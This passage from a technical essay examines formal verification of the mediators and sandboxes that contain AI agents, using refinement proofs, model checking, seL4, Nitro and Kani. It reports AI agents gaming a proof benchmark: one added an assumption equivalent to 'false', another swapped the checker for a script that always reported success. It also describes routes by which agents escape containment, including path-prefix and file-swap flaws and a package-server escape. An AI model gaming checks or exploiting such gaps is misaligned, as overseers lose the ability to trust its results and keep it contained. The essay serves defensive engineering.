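In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the same approach to agent frameworks. They model the frameworks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI as a method that returns an action but has no body. Dafny can't assume anything about which action the method returns, so it accepts the proof only if the framework behaves correctly for every possible action.

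The proof connects an abstract model of the framework, which contains little more than the policy requires, to a concrete model of how the framework operates. It shows that the concrete model refines the abstract one, meaning that every step of the concrete model matches a step the abstract model permits.

The toy mediator can illustrate this. Suppose its concrete version stores r, the number of steps left, which starts at N and counts down, and refuses every request once r is 0. The two models are in related states when r = N − n. Moon and Varshney's boundary-event refinement imposes three requirements:

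- The starting states are related. Here, r is N and n is 0.
- From related states, every concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action, a related event and related states afterwards. The concrete mediator allows a request only if r > 0, which means n < N, so the abstract mediator can allow it too. Afterwards, r − 1 = N − (n + 1).
- If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy. In the toy case, both versions produce identical events, so the policy carries over directly.

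By the soundness theorem, every step of the concrete model satisfies the concrete policy if the abstract model satisfies its own policy for every sequence of actions and the concrete model refines the abstract one. This holds regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the concrete model. The run's starting state has a related abstract state, and matching each step in turn produces an abstract run with the same actions. This abstract run is safe because the abstract model is safe for all sequences of actions. The third requirement then implies that each step of the concrete run is also safe. Dafny has checked this argument for the framework that Moon and Varshney tested.

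The theorem concerns events in a model. It applies to a deployed system only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the framework's typed action interface and the model represents that effect as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. Direct calls from Python, open network access and kernel bugs can violate it. They rely on an ordinary sandbox underneath the framework to handle such routes.

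*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes what can happen if an agent can bypass the mediator. While an approved tool is reading a mailbox, the agent deletes messages from it by another route. A designer could try to model that particular agent's behavior, or use one model that covers every change any agent might cause. Havoc semantics provides such a model for requests that reach the mediator, but only isolation can rule out changes by other routes.

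According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed system can fail because the refinement proof fails, an effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the policy does not express what the operator wanted. Dafny detects only the failed proof. In the classification of escapes, a bypass is either incomplete mediation or a bug in another trusted component, and a policy that does not match the operator's intent is a wrong policy.

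### Capable models and general-purpose actions

The guarantee does not weaken as models improve, because the proof already covers every sequence of actions. A more capable model can choose its actions more cleverly, but it chooses from the same set. Guarantees that rest on a model's training or observed behaviour lack this advantage, since the next model may behave differently. (*Don't Trust the Code* lists containment verification among work that assumes an honest generator, which is hard to square with an AI that may choose any action.)

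Moon and Varshney add that whether the running system matches its specification does not depend on the model's capability either. This is true, but a mismatch is riskier with a more capable model, which is more likely to find it. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through previously unreported flaws in a package server.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on which actions the framework offers. Suppose it adds Shell(c), which runs any command c. A proof can still show that the agent used the shell only when the policy allowed it, but the model represents everything the command might do, including accessing files, opening network connections and running other programs, as a single event. Because the proof doesn't distinguish between these effects, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever confines the shell.

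An action that runs AI-written Python has the same problem, and the sandbox exists to run such code, so a proof about tool calls is not enough. The model has to include the interface through which the running program opens files and reaches the network, as the toy model does, and the engine has to block every other route to them.

### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tested their method on PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. The policy is similar to the toy mediator's. The agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked them. When a check failed, the models could revise the proof file but not the policy.

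The researchers made four runs using two workflows, with and without an "information barrier". In one workflow an agent reads files, and in the other it retrieves documents before answering. With the barrier, the language model that wrote the safety property was given the interface and a template, but not the implementation. Without it, the model was also given the implementation, and might have written a property that merely describes the existing code and so can't reveal errors in it.

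Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more tokens than runs with it.

These figures come from a framework with only four kinds of action, and a wider interface requires more proof cases. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes four years of work with Dafny on the component that decides whether requests to Amazon Web Services are permitted. That component runs a billion times per second, and the new version also had to behave like the old one, so the mediation design alone does not explain the difference in effort.

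PocketFlow's file rule is also weaker than it sounds. Dafny proved only that every recorded path starts with the text of the workspace folder's name. If the folder is /work, /work-old/passwords also starts with that text. A path can also start in the workspace and then use ".." to move out of it. An operator therefore can't rely on this theorem to keep the agent from reading outside the workspace, unless another component resolves the path first.

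### A rule that checked nothing

The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" is true if there are no tool calls. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. A vacuous rule can pass a proof checker while protecting nothing, so Moon and Varshney's pipeline put each specification through three quality gates before the final proof:

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to read and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
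- Vacuity: the pipeline removes most of the invariant and empties the proofs. Dafny must reject this version.
- Discrimination: a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Dafny must reject this version too.

The document workflow passed all three gates with a vacuous rule. Its sensitive action was reading a document, which the agent was allowed to do only for documents on an approved list. The policy template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier, the language model represented each reading of a document as a tool call, so the template's rule did check documents against a list.

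Without the barrier, the model could see that the framework recorded documents separately. The model left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step, so the list was always empty. The rule about tool calls was therefore vacuously true in every state, and no rule covered documents. The gates did not detect this because they test the invariant and the proof as a whole, not whether each policy rule ever applies.

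Moon and Varshney also propose checking that, for each rule, the model can reach a state containing something for the rule to check. In the toy mediator with N of at least 1, a request to read the sales figures adds one opened file to h, and a request for a package adds one message. A reviewer can ask for such an example run for every rule in a policy.

False assumptions can also make a proof worthless. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to prove properties of system designs. One agent "proved" that a widely used coordination protocol reaches agreement by adding an assumption equivalent to "false", from which any statement follows. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark now keeps the design and the target property read-only, rejects new assumptions, and checks each proof in a fresh environment.

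Even rules that apply to something can be too weak. In an example from *Agenra*, the agent should send Alice a cleaned version of a private report. A policy that allows any public text to go to Alice would also let the agent send her unrelated text. *Agenra* adds a rule that the text must come from the cleaning tool, but an attacker's text could also pass through that tool, so another rule is needed about where the tool's input comes from. No proof would have supplied these rules, because the purpose of the task is not part of a prover's input.

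### Listing the paths to the outside

Effect exclusivity is a claim about a particular installation, so someone has to check it there. One way is to list every path from the code to the outside and record which ones pass through the mediator. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) does this for Anima OS, an experimental operating system with a gateway in its kernel that checks AI agents' tool calls. An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all mediated. Son withdrew that claim in a July 2026 revision and reported a new count of 59 paths, 43 of them mediated.

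| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Read-only | No governed resource | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed code | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

According to Son, ten of the 16 unmediated paths are harmless. Five reach nothing that the gateway governs, and the other five only return information, such as the list of available tools. An operator whose policy limits what information the code may read would still have to inspect those last five.

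The remaining six calls are real gaps. Judging by their names, they store and fetch data, read and write a key-value store, and send and receive messages. Such calls could defeat a policy that isolates agents from one another, as the shared package server did at OpenAI. Son's agents run as WebAssembly, a portable code format whose runtime gives them no direct access to system calls, so the gaps concern programs outside that runtime. Son now claims complete mediation only for the sandboxed functions and the tools.

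Excluding the ten harmless paths, the gateway covers 43 of the remaining 49, or 88 per cent. This percentage depends on which paths are listed, and it is a poor measure of safety because an attacker needs only one open path. Son wrote both the operating system and the test program, measured the paths in a single boot, and tested the tools with dry runs. The count covers ordinary synchronous calls and excludes kernel flaws, timing channels and errors in the compiler that confines the WebAssembly code.

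A mediated call can still get a wrong decision. Son's gateway includes a language model that judges whether a call looks dangerous. In a test with 101 calls that Son had labelled, the gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones. The toy proof could not handle the rule "refuse dangerous calls", because it depends on what a request means. For this reason, Moon and Varshney restrict their method to rules about actions, events and state.

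### Proof and bounded model checking

Many teams check a design by exhaustive search within fixed limits instead of proving it sound. They often use TLA+, a language that describes a system by its initial states and permitted steps. As *AgentRFC* (2026) explains, the tool TLC checks every reachable state of a finite version of the system for one that violates an invariant. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead there. *AgentRFC* then replays those steps against a running implementation to see whether the flaw is real.

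For the toy mediator, a designer might set N to 3 and include one file inside the workspace, one outside it, one package and one forbidden address. This gives 15 reachable states with four possible requests in each, or 60 cases in all. If the design had n ≤ N by mistake, TLC would report a run with four allowed requests. But neither this model nor the toy proof can reveal an error in comparing path names, because both label files only as "inside" or "outside".

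Model checking is particularly useful when requests overlap, because the model checker TLC tries every order of steps within its limits. *TraceFix* (2026) notes this for its models of cooperating agents. It also reports any run that would exceed its limit on waiting messages as a violation, so the limit does not silently hide behaviour.

OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* covers overlapping requests to an AI agent platform. In one model, the platform checks a limit and records the new request in a single step, and the model checker TLC should find no violation. In a deliberately faulty version, another request can arrive between the check and the record, and TLC should find a violation. Such pairs also guard against vacuous rules, because the faulty version shows that the rule can be violated. OpenClaw's models are no longer publicly available, so outsiders can't reproduce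 the results.

Alloy, a modelling language based on relations between objects, works in a similar way. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) used it to model an agent's tools and the labels on their data. The search quickly found private data leaking into an external email when the model had no policies, but the model blocked the unsafe flows once policies were added. *A Dual-Engine for Early Analysis of Critical Systems* (2014) explains that a counterexample found within the search limits is genuine, but finding none does not prove that the property holds beyond them.

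The argument for stopping there is the small-scope hypothesis, which *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008) describes as the expectation that a high proportion of specification errors appear in small examples. The hypothesis is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but not a guarantee. Cheng and colleagues report a counterexample from a specification of MongoDB, a database. A transaction could see inconsistent data if it used two routers with different read times, but the model checker missed this because its configuration had only one router. The check in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, is similarly limited. It used a model with a single agent, so the result does not cover agents that act at the same time.

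A proof has no such size limit, but it usually takes more work. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* estimates that an unbounded proof of its own design would take several months. AI agents may reduce that work. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four OpenAI models, proved 31 of 70 properties, with three attempts at each. The attempts cost $329 in total, or about $11 per property proved. The successful proofs averaged 504 lines per property. The model proved all 15 properties of one protocol for keeping processor caches consistent, but none of the 18 for ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. No model completed the benchmark's only refinement proof.

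The toy mediator is far simpler than those systems, so proving it sound should be quite feasible. It makes sense to run a model checker first, because it finds ordinary mistakes quickly and returns a concrete run that shows each one. The designer can then try to prove the version that passes. The agents in the benchmark similarly used counterexamples to improve their invariants. Even a failed proof attempt can help by exposing problems in the specification. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications, most of which people had already model-checked heavily.

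Amazon Web Services has long used TLA+ for its critical services, and Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, call it central to the company's approach. Amazon Web Services (2023) describes it as good for exploring designs quickly but weak at preventing code drift, in which programmers change the software and the model no longer matches it. An unbounded proof in TLA+ has the same weakness, because it is still a proof about the model.

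## Connecting the proven design to the running code

The proof about the three-rule mediator covers a table of requests and conditions, and somebody still has to write the program. Suppose the workspace is the folder /work, and a programmer turns the row for reading files into this Python function:

```python
def read(path):
    global n
    if path.startswith("/work") and n < N:
        n = n + 1
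        return open(path).read()
    raise PermissionError
```

The function follows the row almost word for word, but it can open files outside the workspace. The proof is still valid because the function is not part of the model.

### Where the design proof stops

The table's condition for a read is "p is inside the workspace". The proof assumed that the mediator always decides this correctly, but the code uses `startswith`, which only compares text. Like PocketFlow's proved rule, this test accepts /work-old/passwords, and it also accepts paths that leave the workspace through "..". To fix it, the programmer can first resolve the path, which means removing every ".." and following every symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another path), and then compare whole folder names.

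That repair isn't enough if the file system can change between the check and the opening. In the model, checking and opening are one indivisible step, but the repaired program needs at least two system calls. It first checks that a path leads into the workspace, then opens whatever the path leads to at the moment of opening. If another process replaces the file with a symbolic link in between, the mediator opens a file it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The toy mediator blocks all writes, so the AI-written code could not make the swap itself, but a coding agent has to be able to write in its workspace.

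Attempting a refinement proof would expose both faults. Moon and Varshney's method requires every concrete step to have a matching abstract step with a related event. The Python function can open a file outside the workspace, an event that no step of the model produces, so the proof would fail on this row.

One repair is to let the kernel check and open the path in a single operation. Linux's openat2 system call can open a path relative to a given folder and refuse if the path leads out of it. The program then checks and opens in one step, as the model does. This match depends on the kernel resolving paths correctly, so that assumption belongs in the trusted computing base.

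The request can also change after the check. Some mediators inspect the arguments of a system call and then tell the kernel to continue the call. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* calls this unsafe, because another thread of the program can alter the arguments in memory after the inspection. In its own design, each proposal carries a token that records which version of the state the untrusted code read. The mediator checks the token again after taking its lock and rejects the proposal if the state has changed. Mistakes with paths also occur in well-reviewed sandbox software. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a symbolic-link flaw in Firecracker's jailer.

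### Refinement down to the binary

The most complete way to connect the design to the code is to prove that the program itself does only what the design allows. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C code. A microkernel is a kernel that only manages memory, isolates and schedules processes, and passes messages. seL4's developers specified the correct behaviour of every system call in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which helps people write formal proofs and checks each step. In 2009, they reported a machine-checked proof that the C code meets this specification, which implies that the kernel never crashes or hangs.

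That proof covered the C source, but a compiler could still have introduced errors when translating it. Later work compared the binary produced by GCC, an ordinary compiler, with the verified source, so users of the supported versions need not trust the compiler. Further proofs show that the kernel protects the integrity and confidentiality of the processes it isolates. Together, the proofs connect the security properties to the specification, the specification to the C code, and the C code to the machine instructions. Code that compared text instead of testing for "inside" would break such a chain of proofs, because its behaviour would not match the specification.

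The chain is expensive. The proofs run to about 500,000 lines, or 50 for each line of C. The developers estimate that the kernel cost $400 per line of code, or about $4 million in total. By their estimates, that is twice the price of an ordinary kernel of the same kind, but less than the $1,000 per line for kernels built to a similar standard without proofs. Changing the code is also slow, because the proof may then need repair.

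The guarantee depends on the processor and the configuration. The project has proofs for Arm, Intel x64 and RISC-V processors, but not every property is proved on each, and the comparison with the binary covers only some of them. The 2009 proof covered a single processor core, and a proof for several cores is still in progress. Since 2019 the kernel has included an extension for isolating programs in time, and its developers expect to finish proving the extension's C code in the third quarter of 2027. A buyer therefore has to check that the exact version and settings in use are on the project's published list of verified configurations.

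For a sandbox, seL4 offers a strong form of complete mediation. A process can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and the operations allowed on it. An operator could give the untrusted code a single capability, for sending messages to the mediator, and the kernel proof would rule out other routes through the kernel. But programs that run on top of seL4, outside its proofs, handle files and network connections. The faulty `startswith` test would still be a bug in a mediator running on seL4, so the mediator needs its own proof.

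#### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has applied full refinement to part of a commercial hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This small component runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's addresses into physical memory. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the rest of the hypervisor can reach customer data only through the engine's small set of functions. This is the mediator pattern again, with most of the hypervisor untrusted.

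In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) describes how the team carried out the proof. They defined μRust, a restricted form of Rust, and gave it an exact meaning in Isabelle/HOL. They specified each function in separation logic, which can express that code uses only certain parts of memory. They then worked backwards from the result each function should produce to the conditions that must hold before it runs. They used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, for the locks that keep processor cores from interfering with one another.

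The proofs establish that the verified operations behave as specified, terminate and make no memory errors. They also establish two security properties:

- Confidentiality: if two runs differ only in one virtual machine's private data, an observer can't tell them apart, except through information that the machine may release.
- Integrity: operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other one unchanged.

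Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) reported that the total had grown to about 330,000.

AWS's accounts differ on how much of the engine the proofs cover. Mulligan claims in the announcement that behaviour is correct "for all operations". Chong and colleagues use the same phrase but then give a narrower list of what is complete: the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and part of the handling of faults and interruptions that AWS calls aborts. PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller were still to be completed. The narrower list is the one to rely on, and Saidi's description of the coverage agrees with it.

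The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler is correct, whereas seL4's proof covers the compiled binary on some platforms. Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. AWS has already released its general proof library, AutoCorrode.

Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* calls the engine the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Researchers had verified hypervisor software before, including SeKVM, a version of the KVM hypervisor with a small verified core, which Mulligan names as an inspiration. The new step is running such a component under a large commercial service. The verified engine separates a rented machine from other customers' machines. If an operator runs many sandboxes inside that machine, only the operator's own engine separates them from one another.

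### Code generated from a verified source

Another approach, which takes less work, is to write the program in a language with a built-in verifier and compile it into the rest of the system's language. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow. They wrote an executable version in Dafny, attached a contract to each method, and had Dafny prove that the methods refine the model. Dafny's compiler then produced the Python program, so nobody could introduce an error by copying the condition `n < N` by hand.

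Some handwritten code remains. A parser has to turn the language model's text into one of the framework's typed actions, and a small piece of Python, the shim, passes that action to the verified code. The guarantee also depends on Dafny's verifier and compiler. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem holds for their model of how the framework operates, not for the running Python.

In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence that the translation preserved the rules. But the tests relied on the program's own record, which would not show an effect that bypassed the verified code.

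Even a perfect compiler would carry the path error in PocketFlow's proved rule into the generated Python. Correcting the rule in Dafny would remove that error, but handwritten code outside the proof would still have to open the file, because opening a file is an operation of the surrounding system. That code could check a path and then open a different file. The designer should therefore limit the handwritten part to a single call that checks the path and opens the file in one step, and review that call by hand.

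Most of the effort goes into writing a specification that matches what the software has to do, which helps explain why AWS's authorisation component took years and PocketFlow did not.

### Checking untrusted programs before they run

Seccomp filters and virtual machines don't rely on any property of the program they confine. Another approach is to inspect an untrusted program first and run it only if it has a narrow property, usually that it stays within its own memory and jumps only to permitted instructions. The program can then reach the outside only through functions that the host provides, and calls to those functions go through the mediator.

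Proof-carrying code is the most general version. The host publishes a safety rule, and the producer sends machine code together with a proof that the code obeys it. The host works out from the code which logical statement must be true for the code to obey the rule, then checks that the proof establishes that statement. The producer has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the host's check is mechanical. If somebody alters the code on the way, the host admits it only if the proof still shows that it obeys the rule. The host has to trust the rule, the proof checker and the description of the processor that the checker uses, but not the producer or the producer's compiler.

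Under this approach, every new AI-written program needs its own proof. Fault isolation avoids this problem by adding guards that a simple verifier can recognise. A compiler places extra instructions before each memory access or jump to force the address into the program's own region. A separate verifier then scans the finished binary and rejects it if any dangerous instruction lacks its guard. The verifier also has to rule out jumps that land between a guard and the instruction it protects. Google's Native Client used this technique to run machine code in a web browser. The guards slow the program somewhat, and the verifier may reject harmless programs that do not follow its pattern.

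WebAssembly has similar guards by design. A program refers to its memory by position within one block, and the runtime's compiler adds any checks needed to keep each access inside the block. A compiler bug could remove a check. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, and another is to check every binary it produces.

VeriWasm takes the latter approach. A *Research Statement* by one of its developers explains that it replaces the hard problem of verifying a whole program's isolation with automatic checks of several local properties. The cloud company Fastly used VeriWasm on its production platform to check that one customer's code could not reach another customer's memory or the platform's. The Lucet WebAssembly compiler also adopted it.

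These checkers become part of the trusted computing base. The Linux kernel has one for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the kernel. The checker tracks which values each variable could have and rejects programs that might use a bad address. Its developers have to combine several kinds of approximate arithmetic and keep it fast, and a mistake can let a hostile program run in the kernel.

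Most AI-written code is in Python, which runs through an interpreter. An operator can compile the interpreter to WebAssembly and check that binary once, because the interpreter reads the model's scripts as data. The operator must do the same for any package that contains machine code. None of this prevents the path error, because an isolated program still relies on the host to open files by name, and a host function with the faulty test would open the wrong ones.

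### Proofs about selected functions

Firecracker's developers verified a few functions, rather than the whole program, using Kani, an open-source model checker for Rust (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026, *Kani*). A developer writes a proof harness, which resembles a unit test but does not specify the input values. Kani unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of passes, turns the resulting program into a logical formula, and uses a solver to search for inputs that make a check fail. It checks for arithmetic overflow, invalid pointers and out-of-bounds access automatically.

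If a loop could run for more passes than the bound allows, Kani reports a failure, so a bound that is too low can't hide a fault without warning. This safeguard doesn't cover limits on input size, which the developer chooses. In an example from *KaPilot* (2026), a tool that uses language models to write specifications for Kani, the harness for a string-length function supplies a 32-byte array, so a successful run doesn't check the function on longer arrays.

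If the toy mediator were written in Rust, a harness could leave n and N unconstrained and assert that the count never exceeds N. If the programmer had mistakenly written n ≤ N, the assertion would fail at n = N. Another harness could try every path up to a chosen length.

Finding the file swap takes more care because Kani can't run the real file system. The developer has to supply a stub, a stand-in for the system call. Kani will report the flaw if the stub may return a different file each time the program uses the same path, but if the stub always returns the same file, the harness will succeed and the flaw will remain. Kani also wouldn't find two simultaneous requests that both pass the check before either is counted, because it models programs without threads.

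#### Firecracker's harnesses

The Kani team (2023) reported that a Kani researcher and a Firecracker engineer worked together for seven months, and that the project had 27 harnesses by August 2023. Delmas and colleagues count 34, which run on every code change and take 21 minutes. The published harnesses concern two components.

The rate limiter keeps one microVM from taking more than its share of disk or network capacity. Transferring data uses up the microVM's tokens, which are replenished at a fixed rate. The harness checks that a microVM can't transfer more than its limit in any one-second interval. It lets the limiter's settings and the clock readings take any value, assuming only that the clock never runs backwards, so it covers timings that would be hard to reproduce in a test.

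The engineers already had a handwritten proof for this code and expected Kani to confirm it, but Kani reported a failure. If two tokens returned every 3 nanoseconds and 11 nanoseconds had passed, the program granted 11 × 2 ÷ 3 tokens, rounded down to 7. Seven tokens take 10.5 nanoseconds to return, but the program rounded this down too and recorded only 10 nanoseconds as used. The remaining half nanosecond could therefore count toward the guest's tokens twice. The handwritten proof contained a rounding mistake at the same point.

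The fault let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01 per cent in some cases, so its practical effect was small, but it shows that an informal proof and a program can share an error. It was the most significant of the five bugs that Kani's harnesses exposed in the rate limiter.

The other component is VirtIO, the protocol through which a guest and Firecracker exchange disk and network requests in shared memory. The guest can write anything there, so the harness fills the guest's memory with arbitrary values. It checks that Firecracker notifies the guest whenever one particular section of the VirtIO standard requires it. To keep the formula manageable, the developers fixed the queue at 256 entries, put its parts at fixed addresses and used a single region of memory. Two passes were enough as a bound on the search through that region. A separate harness, which checked only that the code can't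 crash, showed that a guest could crash Firecracker at boot by placing part of a queue in addresses reserved for devices.

Limits on bandwidth, correct notifications and the absence of crashes are useful, but none of them proves that guest code can't escape. Despite the harnesses, several releases contained an out-of-bounds write in an optional part of the VirtIO code (NVD, *CVE-2026-5747*).

#### Contracts in place of bounds

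Some loops are too long to unroll. Firecracker's rate limiter computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, which can take 93 passes. Kani did not finish checking all inputs within an hour. Delmas and colleagues then added a loop invariant, so Kani had to check only one arbitrary pass, much like the inductive case in the proof about the mediator's design. The check took 0.54 seconds and covered any number of passes.

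The contract that other functions can rely on guarantees only that the result is greater than zero, because the solver could not use the invariant to prove that the result divides both inputs. A function that always returned 1 would satisfy the same contract. Readers therefore need to see a contract's text to know what has been verified.

### Testing the program against its model

The remaining methods compare the program with its model on particular runs, so they do not cover every input. Cedar, an open-source language for writing policies about who may do what, is checked by differential testing. Its developers maintain a formal reference model alongside the production engine, and a test generator gives both the same inputs. Any difference in their answers reveals a fault in one of them.

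For the toy mediator, the model could represent a path as a list of folder names, while the program works on text. The two would give different results for a path like /work-old/passwords, so the test would reveal the bug once the generator produced one. A generator that strings random letters together would almost never produce such a path, so the tester has to make it favour near misses, such as similar folder names and paths with "..". The test is easy to repeat after each change, and the production program can be in any language. The method gives no guarantee about inputs that the generator has not produced.

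Delmas and colleagues found one Cedar bug that had survived this testing. A function that checks whether a text contains at least two occurrences of another could crash if the text to search for was a character that takes up several bytes. They list eleven bugs in all that Kani found in four projects:

| Project | Bugs found by Kani | Methods that had missed them |
|---|---|---|
| s2n-quic, network protocol software | 1 | Tests and fuzzing |
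| s2n-quic | 1 | Tests (fuzzing also found it) |
| Firecracker | 2 | Tests and fuzzing |
| Cedar | 1 | Tests and differential testing |
| Hifitime, a library for calculating with time | 6 | Tests |

The paper describes all eleven as bugs that testing and fuzzing missed, but its own list shows that fuzzing missed only three. For Hifitime, it mentions only ordinary tests. The Firecracker row is also incomplete, since the Kani team had reported six bugs in Firecracker in 2023. Still, in one s2n-quic case, Kani took 20 seconds to find a fault that the fuzzer missed in 16.8 million runs over more than ten minutes. The fault occurred where a number's encoding grows from one byte to two, a point that random inputs rarely hit.

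Readers can't use the list to rank the methods, because it contains only bugs that Kani found. A fair comparison would also count the bugs that the other methods found and Kani missed, including those in code that Kani can't model.

#### Comparing logs with a TLA+ design

Differential testing works well when each input produces one answer. When several requests overlap, many orders of events may be correct, so there is no single answer to compare. Trace checking handles this case by having the program log each request, the decision and the new value of n. A tool then searches for a run of the TLA+ design that would produce the same log. If the program allows a request when n is already N, no run matches, and the tool can identify the first log entry that the design does not allow.

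Checking logs against the design also helps catch code drift, because the logs may stop matching the design once the software no longer follows it. This takes a moderate amount of work. The team can reuse a design it has already checked, but someone has to put the log entries in the right places. In a program with several threads, entries can reach the log in a different order from the events, which causes false alarms.

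The log must also contain the fact the policy depends on. If the mediator logs the path it received, then after a file swap the log still contains an ordinary path inside the workspace, and trace checking finds nothing wrong. To expose the swap, the mediator would have to log the identity of the file it actually opened.

### Whether AI provers lower the cost

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Hifitime, a library of about 9,500 lines of code. Delmas and colleagues used an AI coding assistant to add 125 contract annotations to it. The researcher chose the functions and reviewed the assistant's proposals, while the assistant ran Kani and revised whatever failed. The library ended up with 153 harnesses, and they found six previously unknown bugs. One was a wrong sign in a conversion between units of time, which was recorded as correct in an existing test.

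This suggests that an assistant can do much of the drafting, particularly because Kani's contracts are ordinary Rust expressions. The case study does not compare the hours needed with and without the assistant, so it is unclear how much time it saved. The amount of annotation had also been falling for other reasons. Delmas and colleagues cite projects in Verus with about 5 lines of proof for each line of code, a tenth of seL4's ratio, though the properties and programs differ too much for a direct comparison.

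Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust the specifications that the assistant writes, because Kani checks each one against the code. They point to three faulty contracts that Kani caught, but two made the solver time out and the third did not compile, so none was a false statement about the program. Kani would reject a false contract, but it would accept one that is true but too weak, such as a guarantee that a divisor is greater than zero, so a person still has to decide whether the contracts together imply the policy.

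Evidence about refinement is less encouraging. Moon and Varshney's pipeline, which used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specifications and proofs, completed a refinement proof for a framework with four kinds of action. But none of the models tested in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark completed its only refinement proof. AI provers already reduce the work needed for contracts and small proofs, but a builder should still budget for specialists to verify a kernel or a hypervisor.

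### Choosing a method

The methods combine well. The toy mediator is small enough to generate from a verified source, a single kernel call can prevent the file swap, and differential testing can compare the mediator's path handling with the model after every change. The table gives a starting point for other components. Its sizes are rough guides based on the projects above.

| Code to be checked | Rate of change | Stakes | Suitable method | What remains |
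|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel or isolation core of about 10,000 lines | Rare | Many customers depend on one boundary | Full refinement, down to the binary where the platform allows | Hardware, timing, and services that run on top |
| Decision logic of a mediator, up to a few thousand lines | Every few months | One wrong decision exposes files or the network | Code generated from a verified source | Shim, compiler, language runtime |
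| Untrusted machine code or WebAssembly of any size | Every run | The code shares a process with the host or other customers | Automatic check of each binary | The checker, and the functions that the host provides |
| Large Rust program with a few critical functions | Daily | A fault in those functions crosses the boundary | Kani harnesses on every change | Other functions, threads, larger inputs |
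| Policy engine with an executable model | Daily | The operator can detect and reverse a wrong decision | Differential testing | Inputs that the generator never produces |
| Several processes that act at the same time | Weekly | Faults depend on the order of events, and the operator can repair the damage | Trace checking against a TLA+ design | Runs and facts that the log leaves out |

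## Listing what a proof leaves on trust

Every proof about a mediator has conditions. The proof for the three-rule mediator assumes that the test for "inside the workspace" is right and that requests arrive one at a time. It also depends on things that don't appear in the theorem, such as a correct compiler. Anyone who relies on the proof needs a single list of all these conditions, with somebody responsible for checking each one.

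### Drawing up the inventory

The inventory has six headings: specification, unverified code at the edges, compiler and verifier, operating system and runtime, hardware, and deployment. To fill it in, a builder can start from the theorem and work outwards:

1. Write out the theorem with all its conditions, and note which version of the program it covers. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning form the specification.
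2. Have the verifier list every statement it accepted without proof. Most verifiers let a programmer assume a fact or skip a function's body, and each such place belongs in the inventory.
3. Follow one request from the untrusted program to the disk and back. Whatever it passes through outside the proof is either edge code or part of the operating system and runtime.
4. Follow the mediator from its source code to the running program. This adds the verifier, the compiler, any linked libraries and the processor.
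5. Compare the theorem's conditions with the actual installation. Conditions that depend on a setting go under deployment.

For each entry, the builder then records who checks it and how a failure would show. A crash is noticed without testing, but somebody has to test for a mediator that silently opens a file it should not. Entries that can fail silently and that nobody checks need attention first.

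In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) calls a list of what a proof leaves on trust a "trust manifest" and checks it with a tool that searches the code for skipped proofs and rejects the code if they differ from the manifest. When Philipp's agents planted faults to test the tool, it missed an assumption in a file with an unusual extension and a marker split across two lines. A repaired version finds both, but it still does not expand macros, so it could miss others.

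### Unverified code at the edges

Proved code needs unproved code to connect it to the network, the disk and its users. Researchers have found most of the bugs in verified systems in this connecting code.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs of their implementations. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation for hidden assumptions, testing the servers with a network and file-system fuzzer, and checking each system for bugs already found in the others or in unverified systems.

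| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect only once |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | None |

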